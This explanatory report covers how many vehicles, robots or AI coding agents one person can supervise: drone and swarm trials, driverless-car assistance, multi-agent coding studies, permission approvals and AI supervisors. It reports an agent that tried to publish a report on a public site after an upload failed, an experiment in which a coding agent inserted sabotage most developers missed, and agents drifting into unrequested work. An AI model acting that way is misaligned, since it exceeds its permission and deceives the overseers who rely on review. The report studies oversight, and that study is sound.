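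A spare pilot could cover these periods, but he would reduce the saving from three people to two. He would also have to follow the mission while he waited, so that he knew what the aircraft had been doing before he took it over. One spare pilot shared among several consoles would cost less, provided the consoles did not all become busy at once.

The four-aircraft test showed that the equipment worked and that a pilot could manage one attack while three other aircraft circled. It is much weaker evidence that a pilot could manage a day with two attacks. The arrangement does not seem to have become standard for military drones. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for engineering and operations, cites a 2019 statement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that military drones still typically needed at least one operator each. DARPA's CODE programme instead gave the aircraft more ability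 to cooperate. In its trials, one mission commander supervised several aircraft that could continue working together without communications or satellite navigation. A pilot can leave such aircraft alone for longer than a Predator, which needs a pilot's input whenever its task changes.

### A hundred robots and one commander

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns at US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can, based on the programme's final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

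The robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for hostile people, explosives, information and other things. Some tags could disable a robot by radio until a "medic" revived it. The commander sat in a cold concrete building, out of sight of the robots, and directed them through a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town.

The commander gave orders as tactics, which worked much like plays. When ordering a survey of a building, the commander could name particular robots or a labelled group, or let the software pick suitable robots nearby. Each robot then planned its own route. Drones with low batteries could swap places with fresh ones, and drones that had finished their task flew home.

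The team planned each mission in advance, and the commander released the plan's phases one by one. The plan for 16 November was to use eight tactics to send out all 91 real robots at the start, and 74 of them went out in the first 35 minutes. One order could cover many robots, so the basic fan-out formula, which assumes a separate interaction with each robot, does not describe the commander's job.

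### How hard the commander worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and the noise around them. They counted a score of 60 or more, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100, as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (about 3 per cent) reached that level.

The average covers large differences within a shift. On 16 November, visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible.

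| Part of the 16 November shift | Estimates | In overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With visitors, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 | 16% |
| After most visitors left | 1,216 | 57 | 5% |

Many robots blocked one another's paths at the start. Their automation could clear the blockages, and the commander would normally have let it. But with visitors watching, the commander felt pressure to get the robots moving and gave them extra orders.

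The longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came after the visitors had gone, when the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active, how many were disabled and how many drones needed batteries. Delegation had let the commander send out dozens of robots quickly, but learning what had happened to them took longer. As in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, much of the difficulty lay in finding out what the vehicles were doing.

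The next day's first shift suggests that the number of robots is a poor measure of load. The mobile network failed repeatedly, and nothing flew for more than half an hour. The team then tried two drones in strong winds, and the commander's estimated workload reached overload while the commander was fixing a fault in the display. Average workload for the shift was almost the same as on the day with the visitors.

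The 3 per cent figure comes from an algorithm's estimates, not from the commanders' own ratings, although IEEE Spectrum reported that people could manage the swarm while "feeling overwhelmed" only briefly. The commanders' ratings were usually lower than the estimates. During the long overload on 16 November, the algorithm's estimate was about 61, while the commander's ratings worked out at 39.

Neither number is obviously right. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of another task. The algorithm therefore could not detect when the commander had too much to look at, although one of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the work. The noise meter also failed often, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values around the average. But stress raises heart rate, and Adams and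 colleagues accept that it probably inflated their estimates of physical effort. The true share of time in overload could therefore be above or below 3 per cent.

### The people around the swarm

The commander was the only person directing the robots, but many others kept them working. One team member ran the software that passed on orders. Others watched for safety hazards, handled the robots and changed batteries. A person walked through the launch area with a radio device to revive disabled drones, and the researcher collecting the data relayed messages to and from the commander.

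The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes per battery. If all 81 drones on 16 November had flown continuously, with each battery lasting 15 minutes, someone would have had to change a battery every 11 seconds. They did not all fly continuously, but a commander who had to arrange each change would have had little time for the mission.

The programme's other team divided the job differently, using the five roles listed in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The swarm commander followed the mission without directly controlling any robots. The swarm operator turned the plan into tactics. The health engineer monitored the network and individual robots, and could help investigate faults. The other two roles were field operations officer and support staff. The health engineer could have taken over the kind of question that caused the longest overload in Adams and colleagues'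 study.

The trial is good evidence that one person can direct a large swarm through plans and group orders, with software choosing the robots and a crew looking after them. It can't show how many ordinary operators could do this, because only two people took the commander's role. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface for several hours a week.

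The number in the title also needs some care, because not all the vehicles deployed were real. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team owned 183 real vehicles, 139 of them drones, but did not send them all out at once. After the visitors left on 16 November, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles in the rest of the shift. The team had 91 real ones ready that day, so at least 12 of the 103 were simulated. Simulated robots carry out their orders automatically, while real ones get stuck, lose contact and run out of power. A simulated robot therefore probably adds less work than a real one.

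### Driverless cars: advice or driving

The number of driverless cars per person depends heavily on what the person does. Suppose a delivery van is blocking a lane, and a car sends a request to cross the centre line to pass it. In remote assistance, a person looks at the car's camera images and answers the request or suggests a path. The car still drives itself and should stop if a cyclist appears, whatever the person has said. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a video link.

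A remote driver can handle only one moving car at a time, just as a B-29 gunner with one sight could aim at only one target at a time. A 0.3-second delay on the link hardly matters to an assistant answering a question from a stationary car, but it matters much more to a remote driver. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels four metres in that time, so the driver is braking for a position the car has already left.

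Remote assistance is usually a form of management by consent, because the car requests guidance on an action and waits for an answer before taking it. Waiting is a safe default at the kerb but a poor one on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine, so the car also needs authority to move out of the way without an answer.

A ratio of cars to staff can mislead. For example, a hypothetical company has 1,000 cars on the road and 20 assistants on duty. Each car sends a request for help once every two hours on average, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The assistants then spend about a fifth of their time answering requests, and few cars wait.

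Suppose a power cut turns off the traffic lights and 300 cars request help at once, leaving each assistant with 15 cars to deal with. The average wait is three and a half minutes and the last cars wait seven, even though the ratio is still one assistant to 50 cars. Stopped cars may also block others, which then need help too, so the real queue could be longer.

The company could honestly report one person for every 12 cars instead, because keeping 20 seats filled day and night takes at least 84 people working 40 hours a week. Counting the staff who collect stranded cars would lower the number of cars per person further. To compare two companies, we would need to know how many people are on duty, what they are allowed to do, how often cars send requests for help and how long the slowest answers take.

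The comparison is even harder when the same staff both advise cars and drive them remotely. If five of the 20 people on duty are driving when the lights go out, only 15 can answer questions. Each has a queue of 20 cars, and the last car in each queue waits nine and a half minutes.

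## What happens when one person supervises many AI agents?

Someone who supervises AI agents has to check what they produce as well as help them, and the checking can take longer than everything else she does for them. By contrast, a remote assistant who helps a driverless car get around a delivery van is done once the car has passed it.

Most of the evidence comes from programming. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain that agents do unusually well at programming because a program can check their output and errors show up quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the result, so supervising ten legal agents is probably harder than supervising ten coding agents.

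### A morning with four agents

Suppose a developer maintains the software for an online shop and gives each of four jobs to its own coding agent. Refund adds refunds to the checkout, Export adds a way for staff to download sales as a spreadsheet, Speed makes the sales page load faster, and Tests writes automatic checks for refunds. Each agent edits files and runs the program by itself, and stops when it finishes or needs an answer from her.

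| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer starts Refund, Export and Speed. Tests has to wait, because it depends on how refunds will work. |
| 10:12 | Export finishes, and she begins reading its changes. |
| 10:14 | Refund stops to ask whether customers should get the delivery charge back. She doesn't see the question. |
| 10:20 | Speed finishes. |
| 10:24 | She merges Export's changes into the shop's code, then finds Refund's question. |
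| 10:26 | She has looked up the shop's policy, and Refund starts again. |
| 10:27 | She tries to merge Speed's changes, but Export has already altered the same lines. |
| 10:40 | Refund finishes while she is still sorting out the conflict. Tests can't start until she has checked Refund. |

Refund was idle for 12 minutes over a question that took two minutes to answer. The conflict between Export and Speed took more of her time, but the software that merges code detected it. That software would not detect a conflict in meaning. If Export's spreadsheet adds up all sales and Refund later cancels some, the two sets of changes may merge without a warning and leave the shop with the wrong totals.

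In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their own organisation, mostly researchers and interns, who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Participants typically started a second agent because they were waiting for the first. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took real effort. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate response. One participant could not remember what they had told the first agent by the time it needed attention again.

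Eleven of the 14 participants divided the work so that agents wouldn't change one another's files. This is hard because the developer has to predict which files each job will change. One participant found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

A person supervising several coding agents can't read everything they write, so she has to decide what to skip. According to figures that Long and colleagues cite, coding agents generate 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about five. Three agents running at once can therefore produce text about 20 times as fast as their supervisor can read it.

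### How developers check an agent's work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The examples here are from the shop.

| Kind of oversight | What the shop's developer might do |
|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Forbid every agent to delete customer records |
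| Planning with the agent | Correct Refund's list of steps before it writes any code |
| Watching the agent work | Read Refund's log as it runs, and stop it if it goes wrong |
| Reviewing the result | Read the changed code and try out a refund |

The developers rarely watched their agents work. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had split their projects into small tasks that agents finished quickly. Someone with four agents has even less chance to watch each one, since she can follow only one log at a time. A mistake she could have caught after two minutes then goes unnoticed until the end of the run. But catching it early doesn't always help much. One participant said that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong didn't get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

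They discussed reviewing the result more than any other kind of oversight. They found it hard to understand code they hadn't written. When they asked an agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

Participants took four shortcuts to save time. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the output for anything odd. When working with an unfamiliar programming language or library, some trusted the agent because they could not judge its work.

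These shortcuts can be reasonable, but each can miss certain mistakes. If Refund wrongly assumes that customers always get the delivery charge back, and also writes the tests, the tests will pass despite the mistake. One participant gave the same task to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, which helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

People also supervised agents more closely when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious projects, while others let agents do almost anything on a prototype.

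The interviews are good evidence that experienced developers take these shortcuts, but not that they take more when they have more agents, because the study did not compare people with different numbers of agents. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most delegated only small tasks. They were using agents from mid-2025, so developers may now delegate much longer tasks.

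### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to make it easier to supervise several agents. It warns when two jobs will change the same file, proposes an order for the work, keeps a summary of what each agent has done, and highlights any agent that has finished or needs an answer. In the shop, it might have warned the developer about Export and Speed before she started them, and shown her Refund's question at 10:14.

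Sixteen of the company's researchers and engineers tested ParallelPilot in August 2026. Each worked on two small programs, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes per program to complete six tickets, or written requests for changes. GitHub Copilot's agents wrote the code in both cases. The order and the pairing of tool and program varied across participants. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at it.

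| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents, self-rated (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

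The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. People were much better at knowing when an agent needed them, but they didn't feel noticeably better at correcting it.

The experiment measured the gain in speed but not the quality of the code. The researchers checked only that each completed ticket matched a real change in the program. Participants did not have to review or merge any code, which is where the shop's developer lost most of her time. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine of the 16 participants saw no difference. One said the tool's plan encouraged moving forward and inspecting less deeply.

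Some of the gain may also have come from a five-minute video that participants watched before using ParallelPilot, which covered the tool and the supervision practices behind it. Six of the eight who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it. This would have narrowed the measured gap between working with and without the tool, but it also suggests that a short lesson could provide part of the benefit.

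The tickets limited how many agents participants could choose to run, so the average peak of 3.25 doesn't measure the most agents a person can supervise. Of the six tickets, two changed the same file, two had to be done one after the other, and two were independent. A person could run at most four agents at once without risking a conflict, however good they were at supervising them.

In the interviews, eight of the 14 people usually ran three sessions. Participants' maximums ranged from three to eight sessions at once, although one also described using 20 in the cloud for small, separate problems. A participant with three sessions compared the job to being a quarterback, the same comparison Henry and Moore make for the B-29's top gunner. These numbers are anecdotal because they come from enthusiasts with different jobs, and nobody checked the quality of their results.

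To find the maximum number of agents one person can supervise, researchers would have to assign people different numbers of agents for similar work and then check the finished code. Cummings and Guerlain varied the number in a similar way, giving people 8, 12 or 16 missiles to supervise. The ParallelPilot experiment didn't assign people different numbers of agents, so it can't show when adding another does more harm than good.

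### Fan-out when every result needs a review

The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of how many agents one person can supervise. It divides the time an agent runs alone by the time a person spends on it, then adds one. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its result takes five minutes to review, fan-out is 20 / 5 + 1 = 5. If the review takes 15 minutes, fan-out falls to about 2.3.

Now suppose a better agent can work for 40 minutes without help but produces twice as much to review. Fan-out is 40 / 10 + 1, which is still five. So agents that can work for longer don't automatically let one person supervise more of them. The supervisor switches between them less often, but a mistake can go unnoticed for twice as long.

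This result depends on review time growing in proportion to the length of the run. The table shows what happens if it doesn't, or if the agent has to correct its work.

| Case | Agent works alone | Person's time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Run doubles and review doubles | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 |
| Run doubles and review triples | 40 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.7 |
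| Run doubles, but two of the original five minutes go on recalling the task and stay fixed | 40 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |
| Original task, plus five minutes of corrections and a second full review | 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.5 |

Review time could grow faster than the length of the run because the parts of a large change affect one another. An agent may also become less reliable as it continues. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent might start doing things nobody had asked for. But good automatic tests could make a long run almost as quick to check as a short one, which would let one person supervise more agents.

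The result also fails when agents' changes must be merged, because the time needed to review each agent's work then depends on how many other agents there are. Suppose each review takes five minutes, plus one minute for every other agent whose changes might conflict. With four agents, each review takes eight minutes, so the developer needs 24 minutes to deal with the other three, but an agent can run alone for only 20. She can therefore supervise at most three agents, although the basic formula gives five.

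Supervising five agents would also keep her busy for the whole 25-minute cycle. Under Cummings and Guerlain's 70 per cent limit on busy time, she could supervise only three.

Supervising too many coding agents is less dangerous than supervising too many aircraft. A finished agent can wait an hour for review without running out of battery, so the result is usually a delay. The developer can avoid the delay by reading faster or leaving the review to someone else.

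If she spends only two minutes on each result and passes the 15-minute review to colleagues, her own fan-out rises to 20 / 2 + 1 = 11. Her 11 agents then produce 165 minutes of review work every 22 minutes, enough to keep seven or eight colleagues busy all day. Anyone who measured only her output would miss that work and think one person was supervising 11 agents.

### A company that doubled its output

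Something like this shift happened at a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that other people can review before it joins the shared code. The researchers had records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

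Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier level. Other things at the company changed over the same period, so the whole rise can't be attributed to AI. To estimate AI's share, He et al. measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI tools, and compared that change with the output of the developer's colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times the earlier level.

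Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The basic method gave an average gain of 42 per cent over the months after developers started using AI. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 per cent, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that the stricter methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

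The records show how much developers used AI, but not how many agents each ran at once. They are more useful on review, where the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The number of pull requests also grew, so the next table applies these percentages to 100 pull requests before the rise and 310 after it. The numbers are approximate.

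| What a human reviewer did | Out of 100 before | Out of 310 after |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many without a comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed reviews. Much of the extra work went to AI reviewers, which covered about 19 per cent of pull requests at first and 84 per cent by the end.

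### Did the reviews become superficial?

Suppose a reviewer has an hour a day and receives six changes that each need ten minutes. If 12 changes arrive instead, she can review six and leave six waiting, review six and approve the other six without reading them, or spend five minutes on each. A manager who counts merged changes will notice the growing queue but not the other two responses, so the reviewer is under pressure to choose one of those two.

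He and colleagues measured the fall in human review and in comments, but not how carefully people read. An approval without a comment may follow a thorough reading that found nothing wrong. Reviewers may also have had less to say because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the simple mistakes. Calling the reviews "superficial" is therefore an inference from the records, though a plausible one when there are twice as many pull requests for each reviewer.

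The company's records also showed no sudden fall in quality. The proportion of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly. After merging a pull request marked as AI-written, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. But these measures miss defects that nobody has found and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

Long and colleagues cite an experiment that gives more direct evidence that people miss serious faults. In it, 94 per cent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, and 56 per cent accepted malicious code even when a monitor warned them about it. As they describe it, the experiment did not compare people supervising different numbers of agents, so it does not show that a heavier load caused these failures.

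Many programmers are convinced that load is the problem. Several posts collected for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) have titles that call review the new bottleneck or complain of longer queues. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that oversight may saturate faster than people can intervene. These are arguments about what happens when there is more output than people can attend to, and they don't measure the harm. Measuring it would require knowing how many faults were in the code to begin with, as in the sabotage experiment, and then varying how much each person had to review.

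The company may also have been right to drop some human reviews. Checking a change to the payment system is a better use of a person's time than checking a corrected spelling mistake. The loss was small if the 99 unreviewed pull requests in the table were mostly the safest ones, but it could be much larger if they were the ones that arrived when everybody was busy. The overall shares don't show which is closer to the truth.

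### About 50 workflows and one engineer

Automatic tests can take over part of the checking. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused crashes in Bun. He estimated that a small team would need a year. He used AI agents instead and, after 11 days, had more than a million lines of new code.

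During those 11 days, he ran about 50 workflows, which were repeating procedures that assigned tasks to agents. He does not say that all 50 ran at once. In the step that translated the code, 64 agents worked in four groups of 16. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the first agent's reasoning.

Sumner supervised the workflows rather than the individual agents. Before starting, he spent about three hours working out translation rules with an agent, then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. When he started on the rest, the agents began interfering with one another within about two minutes. They shared one copy of the code, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes. He had the workflow's instructions changed to forbid those commands, so he didn't have to fix the problem agent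 by agent.

He couldn't have reviewed the code in the ordinary way. At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Long and colleagues cite a blogger's estimate that a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. At 30 lines a minute, reading a million lines would take about 14 weeks of eight-hour days.

Bun already had a test suite with about a million separate checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old version and the new one. Sumner could judge the agents' work by a standard they had not invented, and the agents could find something specific to fix in each failed test without asking him. He had not expected the project to work, but changed his mind after a few days, when a large share of the tests began to pass. In terms of the fan-out formula, machines did much of the work that would otherwise have taken up his interaction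 time.

Most projects can't copy this so easily. A translation is supposed to leave a program's behaviour unchanged, so the old tests still apply. If the shop's developer adds refunds for the first time, she has no old tests for them, and somebody has to decide whether customers get the delivery charge back. Tests also miss whatever their authors didn't think to check. Sumner gives examples of memory errors that the reviewing agents found in code that compiled and looked plausible.

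His account is a single case, and he has an interest in it because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the agents he used. Willison (2026) provides some independent evidence that the resulting code was usable. In July 2026, he found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. That shows the code was good enough to release, but not that it has fewer bugs than the old version or that other engineers could supervise as many agents.

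### Mental fatigue

Supervising agents may also tire people in a way that output figures don't show. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. The researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies for Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The survey asked those who used AI to answer yes or no to whether they had ever experienced this fatigue, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

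Fourteen per cent of the AI users said yes. The figure was 18 per cent in software development, 26 per cent in marketing and about 9 per cent among managers, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk, according to Axios.

Someone who had one bad afternoon can give the same answer to this question as someone who is exhausted every day. Respondents also have to identify the cause of their own fatigue, which is difficult if they supervise agents, answer email and work late in the same week. Those with several agents may simply have had more work to do. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people find this work draining, but it can't show that adding an agent causes the fatigue or how many agents it takes for fatigue to begin.

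The ParallelPilot experiment suggests that the number of agents may matter less than how people keep track of them. With the tool, participants ran about one more agent at their peak, yet they rated the mental effort of tracking them lower (2.75 out of 7, compared with 4.63 without it). But they worked for only 20 minutes at a time and didn't have to review the code.

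## How can authority over many AI agents be divided?

Suppose ten coding agents now work on the online shop's software. One of them, Cleanup, is assigned to shrink the database. It finds 40,000 orders that look like leftovers from old tests and prepares a command to delete them. About 300 of them are real orders from customers who are waiting for refunds, and the shop has no recent backup.

The developer could approve every action herself, give the agents standing permissions, have software send her selected cases, or put an AI supervisor between herself and the agents. The numbers in the table are invented. They are based on agents attempting 300 actions an hour that could change something, and they leave out the time she needs to set up each arrangement and review finished work.

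| Arrangement | What the developer decides | Her time per hour | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Whether each action goes ahead | 300 requests of 6 seconds: 30 minutes | She approves the deletion out of habit |
| Standing permissions with limits | Beforehand, which actions need no approval | 20 requests of 30 seconds: 10 minutes | A permission covers more than she realised |
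| Escalation of selected cases | The cases that software sends her | 6 cases of 2 minutes: 12 minutes | The software lets the deletion through |
| AI supervisor | The supervisor's goals, and cases it can't settle | 2 cases of 3 minutes: 6 minutes | The supervisor makes the same mistake as Cleanup |

### Approving every action

Approving each action is management by consent at every step. This is less safe than it looks, because six seconds per request is too short for the developer to discover that some of the orders are real. If she spent 30 seconds on each request, she would need two and a half hours to review each hour of the agents' work.

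Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the figure proves little by itself. In a more informative experiment, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, a number the developer with ten agents would reach in ten minutes.

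The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer protecting her customers' orders. Anthropic also sells the automatic check that it compared with the testers. The 13.6 per cent may therefore be too low for real work, but the true figure seems very unlikely to be near 100.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. A plan to "delete old test orders" would let the developer ask how Cleanup recognises a test order. But people also reject plans because they want a different feature or design, so the figure doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones.

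### Standing permissions

The developer could instead let the agents read any file, edit their own copies of the code and run tests, but forbid them from deleting customer records. She would then make most of her decisions before the work starts.

Users can easily grant agents too much authority through standing permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed whole programming languages such as Python. Allowing a whole language is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete a database.

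A ban on one command may not prevent the harm. Cleanup could still empty the orders by overwriting them with blanks. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automatic check stopped it.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies the distinction between ability and authority to AI agents and argues for enforcing important limits outside the agent. In the shop, the database could refuse every deletion from Cleanup's account, whatever command it tried. Foster would also let an agent that delegates work pass on only part of its own permissions and revoke them later.

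People give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns for newer users to around 9 per cent for experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

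Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise but wait until something needs correcting, a shift from management by consent to management by exception. This is plausible, though people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start. About 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so interruptions aren't always safety checks. The developer also can't interrupt a two-second deletion by one agent while she is reading another agent's log.

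### Sending selected cases to a person

A simple escalation rule would send the developer every irreversible action. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, 300 actions an hour would include two or three irreversible ones, and she could spend several minutes on each.

That estimate comes from Claude's own classification of single actions, often without seeing the surrounding work. This is difficult because a deletion, for example, is reversible only if the shop has a backup. If the software also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the safe actions, it would send her about 15 more cases an hour, and she might start approving those out of habit too.

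Agents can also escalate cases themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Asking helps when an agent is unsure, but the Cleanup agent is confident that the orders are tests, so it has no reason to ask.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate automatic check to block actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user, so many blocked actions never reach a person. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software can return to manual approval.

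In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the check had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, an increase of less than one percentage point over the check alone.

The testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the software check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. They were therefore more likely to miss a dangerous command that the check had also missed. Multiplying the two separate failure rates would underestimate how often both failed.

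The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people to approve routine commands one by one. It is weaker evidence about the automatic check's overall drawbacks, because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check would have blocked. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper, describes a hypothetical case of how false alarms can spread, in which an AI reviewer invents a security flaw, another agent writes an unnecessary fix, and a person has to sort out the result.

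### An AI supervisor

An AI supervisor can allow or block actions, answer the agents' questions, change their instructions and report to the developer. It might ask Cleanup to check for open refunds before deleting anything, provided it knows that the refund system uses the same orders.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested part of this job in a simulated back office for an online retailer. AI supervisors watched recorded runs by other agents. Before each refund, cancellation, email, stock adjustment or final completion, a supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace its action with another. It could intervene only once per run and didn't know whether the run would fail.

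The researchers restored the simulation to the moment of the intervention and let the agent continue five times after the replacement action and five times after its original one. The supervisor's score was the difference in success rates, minus five percentage points for interrupting. Of the 87 runs, 62 had failed and 25 had succeeded.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards but was the weakest of the five live supervisors. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at supervising than at diagnosing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, was one of the two best supervisors, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

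Supervising live was also harder than diagnosing a failed run, because a supervisor had to recognise the problem in time and could act only at certain points, while a diagnostician knew that the run had failed and could change any step. The test is small, and its agents made honest mistakes in a simulation, but it still gives the shop a good reason to test a supervisor on live decisions instead of choosing the model that explains failures best.

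### How many agents per supervisor?

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, treats team size as an economic problem in which a designer chooses how many agents to employ and how strongly to reward them. In the basic model, the agents are identical, greater effort is a greater burden to them, and they dislike unpredictable rewards. For AI agents, Ray interprets this dislike as a preference for safety or a limit on resources.

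The designer can't see each agent's effort, only a noisy measure of the team's total output. Each extra agent adds output, but the noise grows faster than the team. The designer then has to weaken the rewards or compensate the agents for the risk. The team is at its best size when the gain from adding another agent would no longer outweigh these drawbacks.

A supervisor, which may itself be an AI system, can spend resources to make the measure more accurate. If the variance of the noise grows with the square of the team size, Ray's solution becomes:

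n = q² / (16 A r k c² σ²)

Here n is the number of agents, q is the value of a unit of output, c is the workers' cost of effort, and k is the supervisor's cost of monitoring. The agents' dislike of risk is r, and A and σ describe the amount of noise.

If the best team has 16 agents, doubling σ, the noise in the measure, reduces it to four, while halving the supervisor's cost raises it to 32. Surprisingly, the designer buys less monitoring in total when the measure is noisier, because the team is smaller and monitoring per agent stays the same in this version of the model.

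Ray also concludes that the best supervisors should manage the best workers. Suppose a good supervisor or worker has a cost of 1 and a weak one has a cost of 2. The table uses the same formula, with profit in arbitrary units.

| Supervisor | Workers | Best team size | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 16 | 16 |
| Weak | Weak | 2 | 1 |
| Good | Weak | 4 | 2 |
| Weak | Good | 8 | 8 |

Pairing good supervisors with good workers and weak supervisors with weak workers earns 17 in total, while the mixed pairs earn 10. A good supervisor makes a larger team worthwhile, and each place in that team is worth more when a good worker fills it.

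The model helps explain why a team should shrink when its work becomes harder to measure. It is a poor guide to whether ten agents are too many for the shop, because nobody has measured most of its terms for coding agents. It also leaves out the harm that one action can do. An agent that puts in too little effort lowers Ray's output a little, but Cleanup can destroy 300 orders while working hard.

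### When the supervisor shares the mistake

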